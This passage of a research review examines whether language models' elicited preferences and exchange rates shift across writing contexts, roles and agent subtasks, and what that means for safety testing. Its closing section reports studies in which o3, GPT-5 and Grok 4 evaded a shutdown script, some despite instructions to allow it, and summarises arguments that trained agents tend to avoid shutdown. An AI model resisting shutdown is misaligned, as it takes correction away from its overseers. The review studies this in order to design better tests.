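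The researchers first asked the models about 15 countries. Four of the six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two, about democracy and life expectancy, had measurable answers. For each model, question and pair of contexts, they tested whether the model's choices differed between the two contexts, and found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 cases. For Llama-3.3-70B, they also reworded the questions and varied the temperature. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of that model's comparisons, rewording in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%, about what chance would produce at the significance threshold they used.

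The changes also went in the same direction for all five models, which random variation would be unlikely to produce. Compared with its own average, each model favoured the Global South more in video blog scripts and the Global North more when it had no writing task.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes in six categories: human life, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own fate. In each context, the researchers asked about every pair of outcomes 20 times, 10 in each order, and fitted a Thurstonian model to estimate the utility of each outcome. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

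The correlation is high partly because many of the outcomes are far apart in value, as in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. The 60.8% figure is high partly because five contexts form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to change rank. Between any two contexts, an average of 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly, and the average outcome moved 2.5 places out of 50.

Rankings of animals and human lives moved about twice as far across contexts as rankings of world events. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing video blog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

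Claude also had the largest share of significant changes, at 33%, and Llama-3.1-8B the smallest, at 12%. But the average outcome moved about as far in both models, 2.6 places in Claude and 2.7 in Llama. Llama's choices were probably noisier, so fewer of its changes were significant. The difference in shares is therefore weak evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to context.

### How much do exchange rates change?

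To compare exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 in every context. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other and ignored the sign. They then divided the largest of the five resulting ratios by the smallest. The median pair varied by a factor of 1.69 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The headline figure of 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians.

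This measure becomes unstable when a utility is close to zero. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 2 to saving a life and 0.1 to a small gift, a ratio of 20. If the gift's utility rises by 0.1 in another context, the ratio falls to 10, whereas the same rise in the utility of saving a life only increases the ratio to 21. Small denominators probably explain many of the most extreme results. In the most variable 5% of pairs, the ratio changed more than 38-fold, on average across the models. The measure also ignores sign, which can hide a real change. If the gift's utility goes from 0.1 to −0.1, the model now treats the gift as a loss, but the measure shows no difference.

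Noise also raises the figure, because the largest of five noisy readings will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. Random errors of about 20% in each ratio would typically make the largest 1.6 times the smallest. Noise alone would produce a factor of 2.47 only if the errors were about 40%. Errors that large seem unlikely for most outcomes, since each was compared 980 times per context, but they are quite possible for outcomes with utilities near zero.

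The ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts. Noise inflates this number too, but less, and adding more contexts doesn't by itself increase it. It is also more relevant to an agent that moves from one subtask to the next.

When the researchers compared a human life with a gain of $1 million or $100 million, the rate varied 1.89-fold at the median. This is probably the more reliable figure, because such large gains should have utilities well above zero. Trhlik and colleagues say that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. However, the rate is a ratio of utilities, not a price in dollars, so their statement would be right if twice as much money were worth twice as much to the model.

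The logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted suggest that each additional dollar adds less utility. Suppose a model gives $10,000 a utility of 2, $1 million a utility of 3 and $100 million a utility of 4. If the utility of saving a life rises from 3 to 4, its ratio to the utility of $1 million increases by only a third, but its dollar equivalent rises from $1 million to $100 million. The change in dollars could therefore be much larger than the 1.89-fold figure.

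### Preferences or guesses about the user?

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes what a model prefers or only its prediction of what the user expects. A model writing a Reddit post may choose whatever a typical poster would. The video blog script is the clearest case, because the model has to write in the first person as the user. Its choices could differ between tasks without any change in its own preferences, just as a speechwriter can argue for different policies for two clients without changing her own views.

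This explanation fits the questions about taste better than the ones about facts. The audience for an essay has no bearing on which country has the higher life expectancy. Still, context made a significant difference in 31% of the comparisons on democracy and life expectancy, compared with 40% of those on taste. Perhaps the models reasoned differently in each style and so made different mistakes. When writing news articles, they settled on an answer around the middle of their reasoning, while with video blog scripts or no writing task they did so in the final third.

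When given no task, models reasoned in a formal, hedged style much like a school essay. Their rankings also differed more from those in other contexts than the rankings in any other condition except Reddit did. Researchers who ask bare questions are therefore measuring preferences in another, unusual context rather than at a neutral baseline.

The cause of the shifts matters for predicting when an agent's choice will change, even though the agent's immediate choice is the same either way. If the shifts come from guesses about the user, telling the model the user's priorities in every context should reduce the shifts. If they come from a change in how the model values the outcomes, such instructions may help less. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by applying the probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on internal activations to the same outcomes in several writing tasks.

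### Does a preferred outcome make a model work harder?

A model that prefers one outcome to another might do better work when the work brings about the preferred outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among policies and among numbers of lives saved, with the lives grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

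The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. Each trial used two versions of a prompt, one promising an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other promising one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

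The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt. The table shows how often the panel preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
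| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The interval for preferred outcomes is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the effect of an appeal for effort. A larger gap in utility did not help, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The appeal for effort improved the same kinds of work, so the models were not already doing their best.

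It is less clear whether the models treated the promised outcomes as real. A sponsor who will save 1,000 people from terminal illness if an essay wins a competition sounds invented. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models did not simply ignore the promise, but not that they believed it. Developers train models to hold back when a prompt mentions harm, and a model could do so even in an obviously fictional setting. The same lack of effect would appear if the models did not want the outcomes, or if they wanted them but thought the competition was made up.

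An experiment could separate these explanations by offering rewards that the model can verify it received, such as more compute or a choice of the next task. After a few rounds, the model would have evidence that good work is rewarded.

Doubts about whether the promises seemed real also apply to the original choice questions, since a model that picks a kayak doesn't receive one. If models treat such outcomes as fiction, their answers may be weak evidence of what they would do if the outcomes were real. This objection therefore weakens the experiment as a test of motivation, but it doesn't make elicited utilities a better guide to how models act.

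The appeal for effort may also have worked because developers train models to follow instructions, which is a simpler explanation than motivation. An appeal is close to an instruction, while the promise of a prize doesn't tell the model to do anything. The models responded to the appeal partly by writing more, adding about 66 words to the reports on technical failures, and the panel tended to prefer longer entries. A model could therefore write better when the user asks it to, even if it had no motive to win.

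Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This suggests that preferences carry over more easily from one choice to another than from a choice to the quality of work. An agent with subtasks may have to choose which bug to fix and then decide how carefully to fix it. Its answers to choice questions may help predict which bug it chooses without helping to predict how carefully it works.

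### Choosing work and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to do the work they chose, rather than choose between imaginary outcomes. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two professional assignments to begin. To save money, the researchers cut off responses to the assignments after 300 tokens. The models did not know this in advance, so they still had to choose as though they would do the whole job.

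The models had strong preferences. Among ten categories of question, a model's favourite and least favourite were typically more than 600 Elo points apart, so it would choose the favourite over the least favourite about 97% of the time. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Some of the less capable models strongly tended to choose by position. Excluding them weakened this correlation to −0.60 and the correlation for the professional assignments to −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so few models. The evidence that coherence grows with capability is therefore stronger for short questions than for assignments that resemble an agent's work.

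Most of these results concern consistency within one kind of choice, but one connects two settings. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, then made up questions that would lead to similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these questions to ones from real people, often by hundreds of Elo points, so what the models tended to write freely helped predict which questions they would choose. The two settings are quite similar, though, since both lead to prose.

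The models used their free time differently when they had tools. When they could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. When they could also run code and search the web, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The tools gave the models new options, so this isn't a reversal of preferences. But someone who had read only a model's essays would have struggled to predict what it would do with the tools.

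The experiment with shorter and longer tasks comes closest to measuring an exchange rate. For the same amount of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

A single utility function can fit this behaviour if it penalises tedious output more than creative output. As with the bugs in modules A and B, whether the agent is inconsistent depends on which differences count. If only the number of tokens counts, the agent is inconsistent, because it weighs output length differently in different subtasks. If tedium also counts, its choices may be consistent, but a user who pays the same price for every token may not want the agent to treat tedious output differently.

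### Roles and labels

Developers often give a model a role, such as economist or security reviewer, and may give different roles to copies working on the same job. A role could make a model's choices less coherent, or leave them coherent but change which utility function fits them.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-mini made much less consistent choices when given a specialist role. Wen had the model spend budgets on two goods and scored its choices with the CCEI, on which 1 is fully consistent. Its average score was 0.916 with no specialist role, 0.298 as an economist and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert.

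A score of 0.127 is doubtful evidence of changed preferences. Suppose an agent has $8 to spend on two goods, one priced at $1 and the other at $8. It spends everything on the $8 good, and when the prices switch, it again spends everything on the more expensive good. These choices give a CCEI of 0.125. A model that misread prices as returns would choose this way, so the score seems at least as likely to come from misunderstanding the task as from an effect of expertise.

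Other figures in the same study also raise doubts. Wen counted 99 violations of GARP for the agent with no specialist role, almost the same as the economist's 100 and more than the biotechnology expert's 88. Wen also gives an average CCEI of 0.873 for the earlier GPT results, while Andrews gives more than 0.997 for the same experiment.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models roles based on occupations or demographic details, such as age and education. For each role, they ran 100 simulations of 25 budget decisions about risk and another 100 about sharing money. The roles did not detectably change any model's CCEI, a measure of how consistent its choices are with one another. But they did significantly change the models' preferences in games about sharing, cooperation and risk.

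An older paper, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), similarly found that the model's consistency did not depend on demographic details but did depend on how the choices were worded.

A role can also change an exchange rate completely without making a model's choices inconsistent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) asked models to choose between hotel rooms that differed in price and features. When the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro always took the cheapest room, so the researchers could not estimate what it would pay for a view. These choices are consistent with a utility function that depends only on price. But even a traveller on a tight budget might pay slightly more for a better room, so the model may have followed the description too literally.

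Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each set of test questions, because it is unclear whether a model's answers should agree across roles. This makes sense when the roles stand for different people, but less sense when a developer assigns roles, such as economist and security reviewer, to several copies of a model working for one user. The copies may properly have different concerns, but they spend from the same budget.

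A model might also choose differently across roles because it makes more mistakes in some of them, rather than because its preferences change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate these explanations using 24 personas whose intended priorities the researchers set in advance.

Labels on money can have a similar effect, as the lost theatre ticket example showed in people. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including mental accounting, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They gave each model two versions of a management decision that differed only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. They scored the difference between its answers from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no effect.

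GPT-4o scored 0.74 for mental accounting. With the simplest version of the scoring formula, a model gets that score if one answer is nearly four times as high as the other. The other models seem to have been less susceptible on average, because mental accounting ranks only fifteenth in a list that appears to run from the strongest average bias to the weakest.

These models are old, so the result may not hold for current ones, though greater capability doesn't necessarily remove this kind of bias. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. If mental accounting follows the pattern for preferences, newer models could show more of it.

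### From separate prompts to one long run

Most of these experiments compare answers to separate prompts. An agent that moves between subtasks in one run may have its earlier choices in its context, along with the user's overall goal and the remaining budget. This could help it use the same exchange rate throughout, but the agent could also carry over habits from the first subtask that don't suit the second. Differences between separate prompts might therefore overstate or understate the differences between subtasks.

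In the basic version of the experiment by Wang, Yao and colleagues, each model made its 25 budget decisions one after another in a single conversation, with the earlier decisions still visible. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had average consistency scores between 0.994 and 1. When the researchers put all 25 decisions in one prompt, these two models stayed about as consistent, but the smaller Llama and Qwen models became less so. So some models can keep to one set of trade-offs through a long series of decisions. But the decisions in each series were all of the same kind, so the models never had to switch tasks.

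Researchers could test directly for consistent preferences by giving an agent a job with two subtasks, such as repairing a program and writing its manual, and one budget and deadline for both. In each subtask, the agent could pay for a service that saved an hour. Researchers could vary the price between runs to find the most the agent would pay in each subtask.

The test would need two comparisons. Researchers would make the same offer twice within one subtask to see how much the agent's price varied even when the subtask stayed the same. They would then give the agent the subtasks in separate runs, each with the same description of the user's needs, to see whether sharing a run made its prices more alike. They would also have to vary the order of the subtasks, because an agent might become more careful with money as the budget shrank.

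Differences as large as those between writing contexts would not necessarily waste much. In the earlier example of a research agent dividing 100 units of compute, exchange rates that differed by a factor of 1.55 would reduce the value it could have produced by between 1.1% and 1.9%, and a factor of 2.47 would reduce it by between 3.5% and 9%. But anyone who predicted one exchange rate from the other would be wrong by the full factor.

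## How should an agent with task-dependent preferences be modelled?

An observer who expects an agent's exchange rates to differ between subtasks still needs a way to predict them. At least four kinds of model could describe the coding agent with two modules, and each makes a different prediction about the agent's next job.

Suppose the agent's log contains eight decisions. In module A, it fixed a bug that needed 30 units of compute and left one that needed 35. In module B, it fixed a bug that needed 5 units and left five that needed 6 units each. In the formulas below, v is how much the agent values a fix, in units of compute, and c is the compute the fix needs.

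### One utility function plus random error

In the random-error model, a fix has the same value v everywhere, but the agent sometimes chooses badly. The chance that it makes a repair is

P(repair) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(v − c)))

where β measures precision. If β is 0, the agent tosses a coin, and if β is very large, it almost always makes the better choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe this rule, called Boltzmann rationality, as the most common model of approximately rational choice in machine learning.

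Under this formula, a 30-unit repair is never more likely than a 6-unit one. So if the errors are independent, the chance of one 30-unit repair and five refusals at 6 units is at most about 7%, whatever v and β are. One such run could be bad luck, but the chance of the same pattern in two runs is below 0.5%. If the gap between the modules keeps appearing when someone repeats the job, the random-error model is wrong.

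### One utility function that includes the context

The context model lets the value of a fix depend on the module s:

U = v(s) × (bugs fixed) − (compute used)

A model with v(A) between 30 and 35 and v(B) between 5 and 6 fits all eight decisions. It predicts that the agent will show the same cut-offs again whenever it works in these modules.

The context model also predicts that the agent cares which module it works in. A fix in A is worth at least 30 units and a fix in B at most 6, so the agent should give up 24 units of compute to fix a bug in A instead of one in B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note more generally that an agent which adds up rewards across contexts has an incentive to enter the contexts that reward it most. If the coding agent showed no such preference when given a list of bugs from both modules, that would be evidence against the context model.

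### Separate utilities linked by a price

In the shared-price model, each subtask has its own utility function, and the agent chooses how much to do in each subtask s to maximise

uₛ(xₛ) − λcₛ

where xₛ is the result, cₛ is the compute used, and λ is a price that rises or falls until the subtasks together use the whole allowance. If a fix is worth 32 points in A and 5.5 in B, and λ is 1, the cut-offs are 32 and 5.5 units, as in the log.

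This is hard to tell apart from the context model on a single run, but the two differ when the allowance changes. If a smaller allowance doubles λ, the cut-offs fall to 16 and 2.75 units. They should always change in the same proportion, as long as every fix within a module is worth the same. In the context model, the penalty on compute is fixed, so the cut-offs don't change unless the agent runs out of compute.

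The shared-price model fails if extra compute labelled "for module A" raises the cut-off only in A. The agent would then use a separate price for each module, as people do when they keep mental accounts.

### Parts that must agree

In the committee model, the agent consists of several parts, as in the pizza example. It gives up its current option X for another option Y only if

uᵢ(Y) ≥ uᵢ(X) for every part i

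and at least one part strictly prefers Y. Suppose one part values a fix at 5.5 units and another values it at 32. Both favour a 5-unit repair and both oppose a 35-unit one. For anything in between they disagree, so the agent keeps whatever its plan already contains.

The committee model reproduces the log if the plan for module A began with every repair on the list, leaving the agent to strike some out, while the plan for module B began empty. The cut-offs then depend on the starting plans rather than the modules, so swapping the plans should swap the cut-offs. If the cut-offs stay with the modules, the committee model is wrong. Petersen's version, in which the agent may take either of two options it cannot rank, is harder to refute because it allows any choice about repairs that need between 5.5 and 32 units.

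Incomplete preferences can also resemble the context model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an agent that ranks outcomes within a fixed sequence of contexts but has no preference between different sequences. Such an agent could have both cut-offs and still not give up 24 units to work in module A.

The table shows how the gap between the two cut-offs should respond to three experiments.

| Model | Repeat the job | Reduce the compute allowance | Swap the starting plans |
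| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random error | Gap disappears | No lasting gap | No lasting gap |
| Context | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Shared price | Gap stays | Both cut-offs fall in proportion | Gap stays |
| Committee | Gap stays | Gap stays | Cut-offs swap |

### Predicting a new subtask

The context model's perfect fit is weak evidence for it, because the model has a separate parameter for each module. If it had one for every file and every hour of the day, it would fit any log, which is the triviality objection in practice. The models have to be compared on how well they predict choices that were not used to fit them.

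The context model will do well on choices held out at random from modules A and B because it has already learned a value for each module. Holding out a whole subtask, such as a new module C, is a harder test. If the model fits a separate value for each module, it can't predict choices in C until someone connects those values to something observable.

Suppose module A has 6,000 users and module B has 1,000. The log is then consistent with a single rate of between 5 and 5.8 units of compute per thousand users. For a module C with 3,000 users, this version of the context model predicts a cut-off between 15 and 17.5 units. The committee model predicts a cut-off of either 5.5 or 32 units, depending on C's starting plan. A 12-unit bug in C, with an empty starting plan, would distinguish the two models, because the context model predicts that the agent will repair it and the committee model predicts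 that the agent will leave it.

Researchers often score such predictions with −ln(p), where p is the probability that a model gave to the choice the agent made. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, 0.5 scores 0.69, and 0.01 scores 4.6, so one confident mistake can outweigh many good predictions.

Held-out choices cannot show whether β is positive or negative. If β and all the utilities change sign, the Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities, so choices cannot distinguish an agent that pursues its goals from one that works against the opposite goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations does not remove this kind of ambiguity either. In practice, researchers assume that β is not negative.

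### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports a test of this kind across three games. The researchers fitted an elaborate version of the random-error model to choices in one game and tested whether the fitted parameters could predict choices in another.

Three open language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) each played with a scripted partner whose rule was in the prompt. In every round, both players received ten tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, a contributed token returned less than one token to the giver but more than one to the two players combined. In the collective-risk dilemma, contributions below a threshold could cause a loss for both players. In the common-pool game, the players drew on a shared stock that could collapse.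 Their choices also changed an environmental score separate from their earnings.

Apart from a scaling factor, the utility function was

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The number a is the share of concern about money that goes to the partner, and the weights satisfy m + |q| + e = 1. The researchers then allowed for five kinds of imperfect choice: imprecision, discounting of later rounds, planning only one round ahead, a habit of repeating or avoiding the last action, and picking at random.

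A player may contribute little because it doesn't care about its partner or because it doesn't look ahead, so the researchers estimated preferences and mistakes together. For each candidate set of parameter values, they multiplied the probabilities of all the observed actions and combined the result with prior assumptions that favoured good planning. This gave a range of plausible values for each parameter. They used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times to see how much choices varied by chance.

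The researchers also gave the language models 15 choice tests, most of them standard ones from economics and psychology, such as dividing money with a passive recipient. In these tests, with no instructions about what to value, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own money and the other person's. In the games, the weight they gave to their partner's money was close to zero. Predictions based on the test results underestimated the model's own earnings in the final round for all nine combinations of game and model. Poor planning cannot explain this, because in the final round there is nothing left to plan for.

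The environmental weight was also lower in the games, but that comparison is less clear. The tests offered donations to environmental causes or the retirement of emission permits, while the games used abstract units. The language models may not have treated these as the same good.

Predictions from one game to another worked better. Here, the researchers gave the language models personas with set priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted the model in one game and applied it unchanged to another. As a benchmark, they used a player that pursued the persona's intended priorities almost without error. The transferred model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the benchmark. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and Muse's choices in the public goods game when the estimates came from the common-pool game. Estimates from the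 collective-risk dilemma transferred best.

The transferred model also had better probability scores in every case, but the benchmark was easy to beat. It gave almost no probability to any action except its top prediction, so each miss lowered its score sharply, as the researchers acknowledge. A tougher benchmark would have kept the intended priorities and taken only the error rates from the other game.

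The personas also limit what the transfer shows about stable preferences. Both games used the same instruction in the prompt, so similar estimates may only mean that the language models followed it in both. That consistency would still help a developer who gives an agent explicit priorities. The runs without instructions test more directly whether models have consistent preferences of their own, but they covered only three models.

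The exchange rates differed between games even with instructions. For the persona meant to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool game. If the rest of the weight went to money, one environmental unit would be worth about 66, 7 and 0.7 tokens respectively. The figure of 66 is fragile because it comes from dividing by a very small number, but the other two still differ tenfold.

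Some of that difference may come from the common-pool game. Taking less from the stock can both raise a player's own earnings and help the environment, so restraint is weak evidence of which of the two the player values. When evidence is weak, the estimated weight stays closer to its prior average, which was one third. But the gap between the tests and the games is hard to reconcile with one fixed set of weights plus error. The model seems to need weights that depend somewhat on context, at least between separate conversations, since the researchers started each game in a new conversation.

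### Random errors and stable differences

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a language model's error changes when it attempts the same task again. They used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer, and variance is the scatter of the attempts around their own average. The share of the total error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence".

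Suppose the coding agent should fix 6-unit bugs and leave 30-unit ones. If it does the reverse on every run, its squared error is 1 on each decision, all of it from bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. Another agent fixes 6-unit bugs in 80% of runs and 30-unit bugs in 20%. Its average squared error is 0.2, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.8.

The random-error model describes the second agent exactly. That agent has one exchange rate, with a fix worth 18 units in both modules, and makes unpredictable mistakes. The first agent has two exchange rates and is perfectly predictable. A low or high error-incoherence therefore does not show whether an agent's preferences depend on the subtask.

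Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025, on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

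Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers helped more reliably than increasing model size. The researchers collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32, and variance fell in inverse proportion to group size.

Comparisons between language models of different ability need care, because error-incoherence can rise just because performance improves. In the software task, each unit test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a test that passes in a share p of attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the ratio of variance to error, equals p. If an agent improves from passing a test 10% of the time to 90%, its error-incoherence on that test rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The comparison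 of long and short attempts largely avoids this problem, because the two groups had similar scores.

A forum critic argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that this definition has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. One of the paper's researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. For an agent that moves between subtasks in one run, that is the more important question. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, argued that the measure is relevant to safety because a wrong goal is less worrying if it changes between attempts.

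The multiple-choice experiments also mixed two sources of variance. Each question had ten different sets of worked examples in front of it, with three attempts per set. If a language model always gave one answer after some sets and another answer after the rest, the measure would count this as variance, even though the choice was stable in each context. For squared error, researchers can separate the two:

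total variance = average variance within contexts + variance between the context averages

The random-error model describes the first term, and the context model describes the second. A developer could get both terms for the coding agent by running each module repeatedly.

### Expected utility as an approximation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise expected utility theory, but they accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A list of every comparison an agent might make would be enormous and give no guidance about new options. In the example with module C, one rate per thousand users was enough for a prediction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another within a single context, even if not in general. This favours fitting a utility function to each subtask before trying to fit one to the whole run.

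Their main objection to the random-error model is that real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose the coding agent thinks every repair in module B takes six times as much work as it really does. It will seem to care less about those bugs, and none of the four models includes mistaken beliefs. The Boltzmann formula also implies that adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged, which did not hold for the language models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

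Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend "resource rationality" as an alternative to random noise. It treats many errors as the result of using limited computation sensibly. The coding agent's low cut-off in module B, for example, might be a rule of thumb that lets it avoid analysing each bug. If so, the cut-off should move towards the one in module A when the agent has more time to deliberate. If it stays at 5 or 6 units however long the agent thinks, a real difference in priorities becomes more likely.

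They also object that a single number cannot represent a missing preference. One replacement they suggest is a utility with a lower and an upper limit. If a fix is worth between 5.5 and 32 units, and the agent changes its plan only when the change is better at every value in that range, it behaves exactly like the committee.

Their most basic complaint is that utility functions leave out the reasons for a preference, which makes it hard to predict what someone will prefer in a new situation. They propose a three-step model for people, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those evaluations in a way that may depend on the context, and then decides. Some options may remain unranked after the second step.

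To apply this to the coding agent, an observer could ask it to rate each bug's severity and estimate how much it would need to spend to fix the bug. If the ratings and estimates are accurate in both modules, and the agent still spends six times as much per bug in A, the difference comes from how it weighs severity against spending. But each extra step in the model gives it more freedom to fit the log, so testing it requires more held-out choices.

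These objections make a good case that no utility function describes an agent exactly, but they don't show that another model would predict its choices better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper is a broad critical review and doesn't test an alternative against data. For now, the context model seems the best starting point, with a few measurable features of each subtask and a term for random error. Its rankings deserve more trust than its exchange rates, which varied much more between writing tasks. To estimate the error in those rates, an observer can leave out each known subtask in turn, predict its exchange rate from the others, and allow at least as much error when predicting the rate for a new subtask.

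## What do task-dependent preferences mean for controlling agents?

If an agent's priorities change with the subtask, developers learn less from each safety test about how it will behave on other subtasks. This variation also weakens the argument that capable agents will gather resources for some long-run purpose, but part of that argument applies even to an agent whose goal is limited to its current subtask.

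### What a passed test supports

Suppose a developer tests whether the coding agent would skip a backup of the user's data to save 10 minutes, and in module A it refuses. Whether it would also refuse in module B depends on its switching point, the smallest time saving for which it would skip the backup. If the switching point was 60 minutes in module A, a shift in the agent's exchange rate by a factor of 2.5 would lower it to 24 minutes, and the agent would still refuse. If it was 15 minutes, the same shift would lower it to 6 minutes, and the agent would skip the backup.

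A shift of that size is plausible. Trhlik and colleagues found a median factor of 2.47 across five kinds of writing, although some of that is noise. A developer should therefore raise the offer until the agent gives in and report the offer at which it did, because passing by a wide margin supports stronger conclusions about other subtasks than passing narrowly.

In theory, agents could be much harder to control. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training fixes an agent's reward function only for situations the agent has visited, and that all reward functions compatible with training are equally likely. They then consider a new situation in which one action leads to shutdown and others lead to states that the agent can keep revisiting. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the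 reward for one of those states produces another function that fits the training equally well. This new function favours staying on if the agent gives enough weight to the future. With nine such states, at least nine in ten of the compatible reward functions would make the agent avoid shutdown.

On these assumptions, good behaviour in familiar subtasks would reveal nothing about behaviour in unfamiliar ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the assumptions don't describe current models, which learn general features and usually apply them to new cases. The experiments on language models support an intermediate position, because the broad order of preferences tends to carry over while exchange rates often change. If Bales is right that agents will be most consistent in situations they often face, tests built from typical training tasks will make an agent look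 more consistent than it is elsewhere.

Shutdown tests show how much a result can depend on the set-up. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction also gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. In a follow-up with three leading models, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the behaviour by explaining that the models could comply by continuing to request problems.

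Models' resistance to shutdown can also depend on where the instruction to allow it appears. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message (cited in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*).

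These models are now old, and Thorstad argues that one study of one task cannot establish that shutdown resistance is widespread. For the same reason, if every model had complied under a single wording, that would have been weak evidence that they would comply during other work.

A test suite for an agent with subtasks would need to vary at least:

- the subtask, while the offer or instruction stays the same;
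- the point in the run at which it arrives, and how much of the budget remains;
- the subtask that came before;
- the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt;
- whether the agent sees options from different subtasks separately or side by side.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory (the sequence of an agent's steps) into a shutdown test. This would make it easier to run the same test across many kinds of work.

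The number of different subtasks in the suite matters more than the number of repeats in each. If an agent passes in all 30 subtasks drawn at random from the kinds it will meet, and each result is clear-cut, the developer can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about 10% of such subtasks. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 subtasks. A thousand repeats in module A would give a precise estimate for module A but barely reduce the uncertainty about other subtasks.

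### Which steps of the resource argument need a long-run goal?

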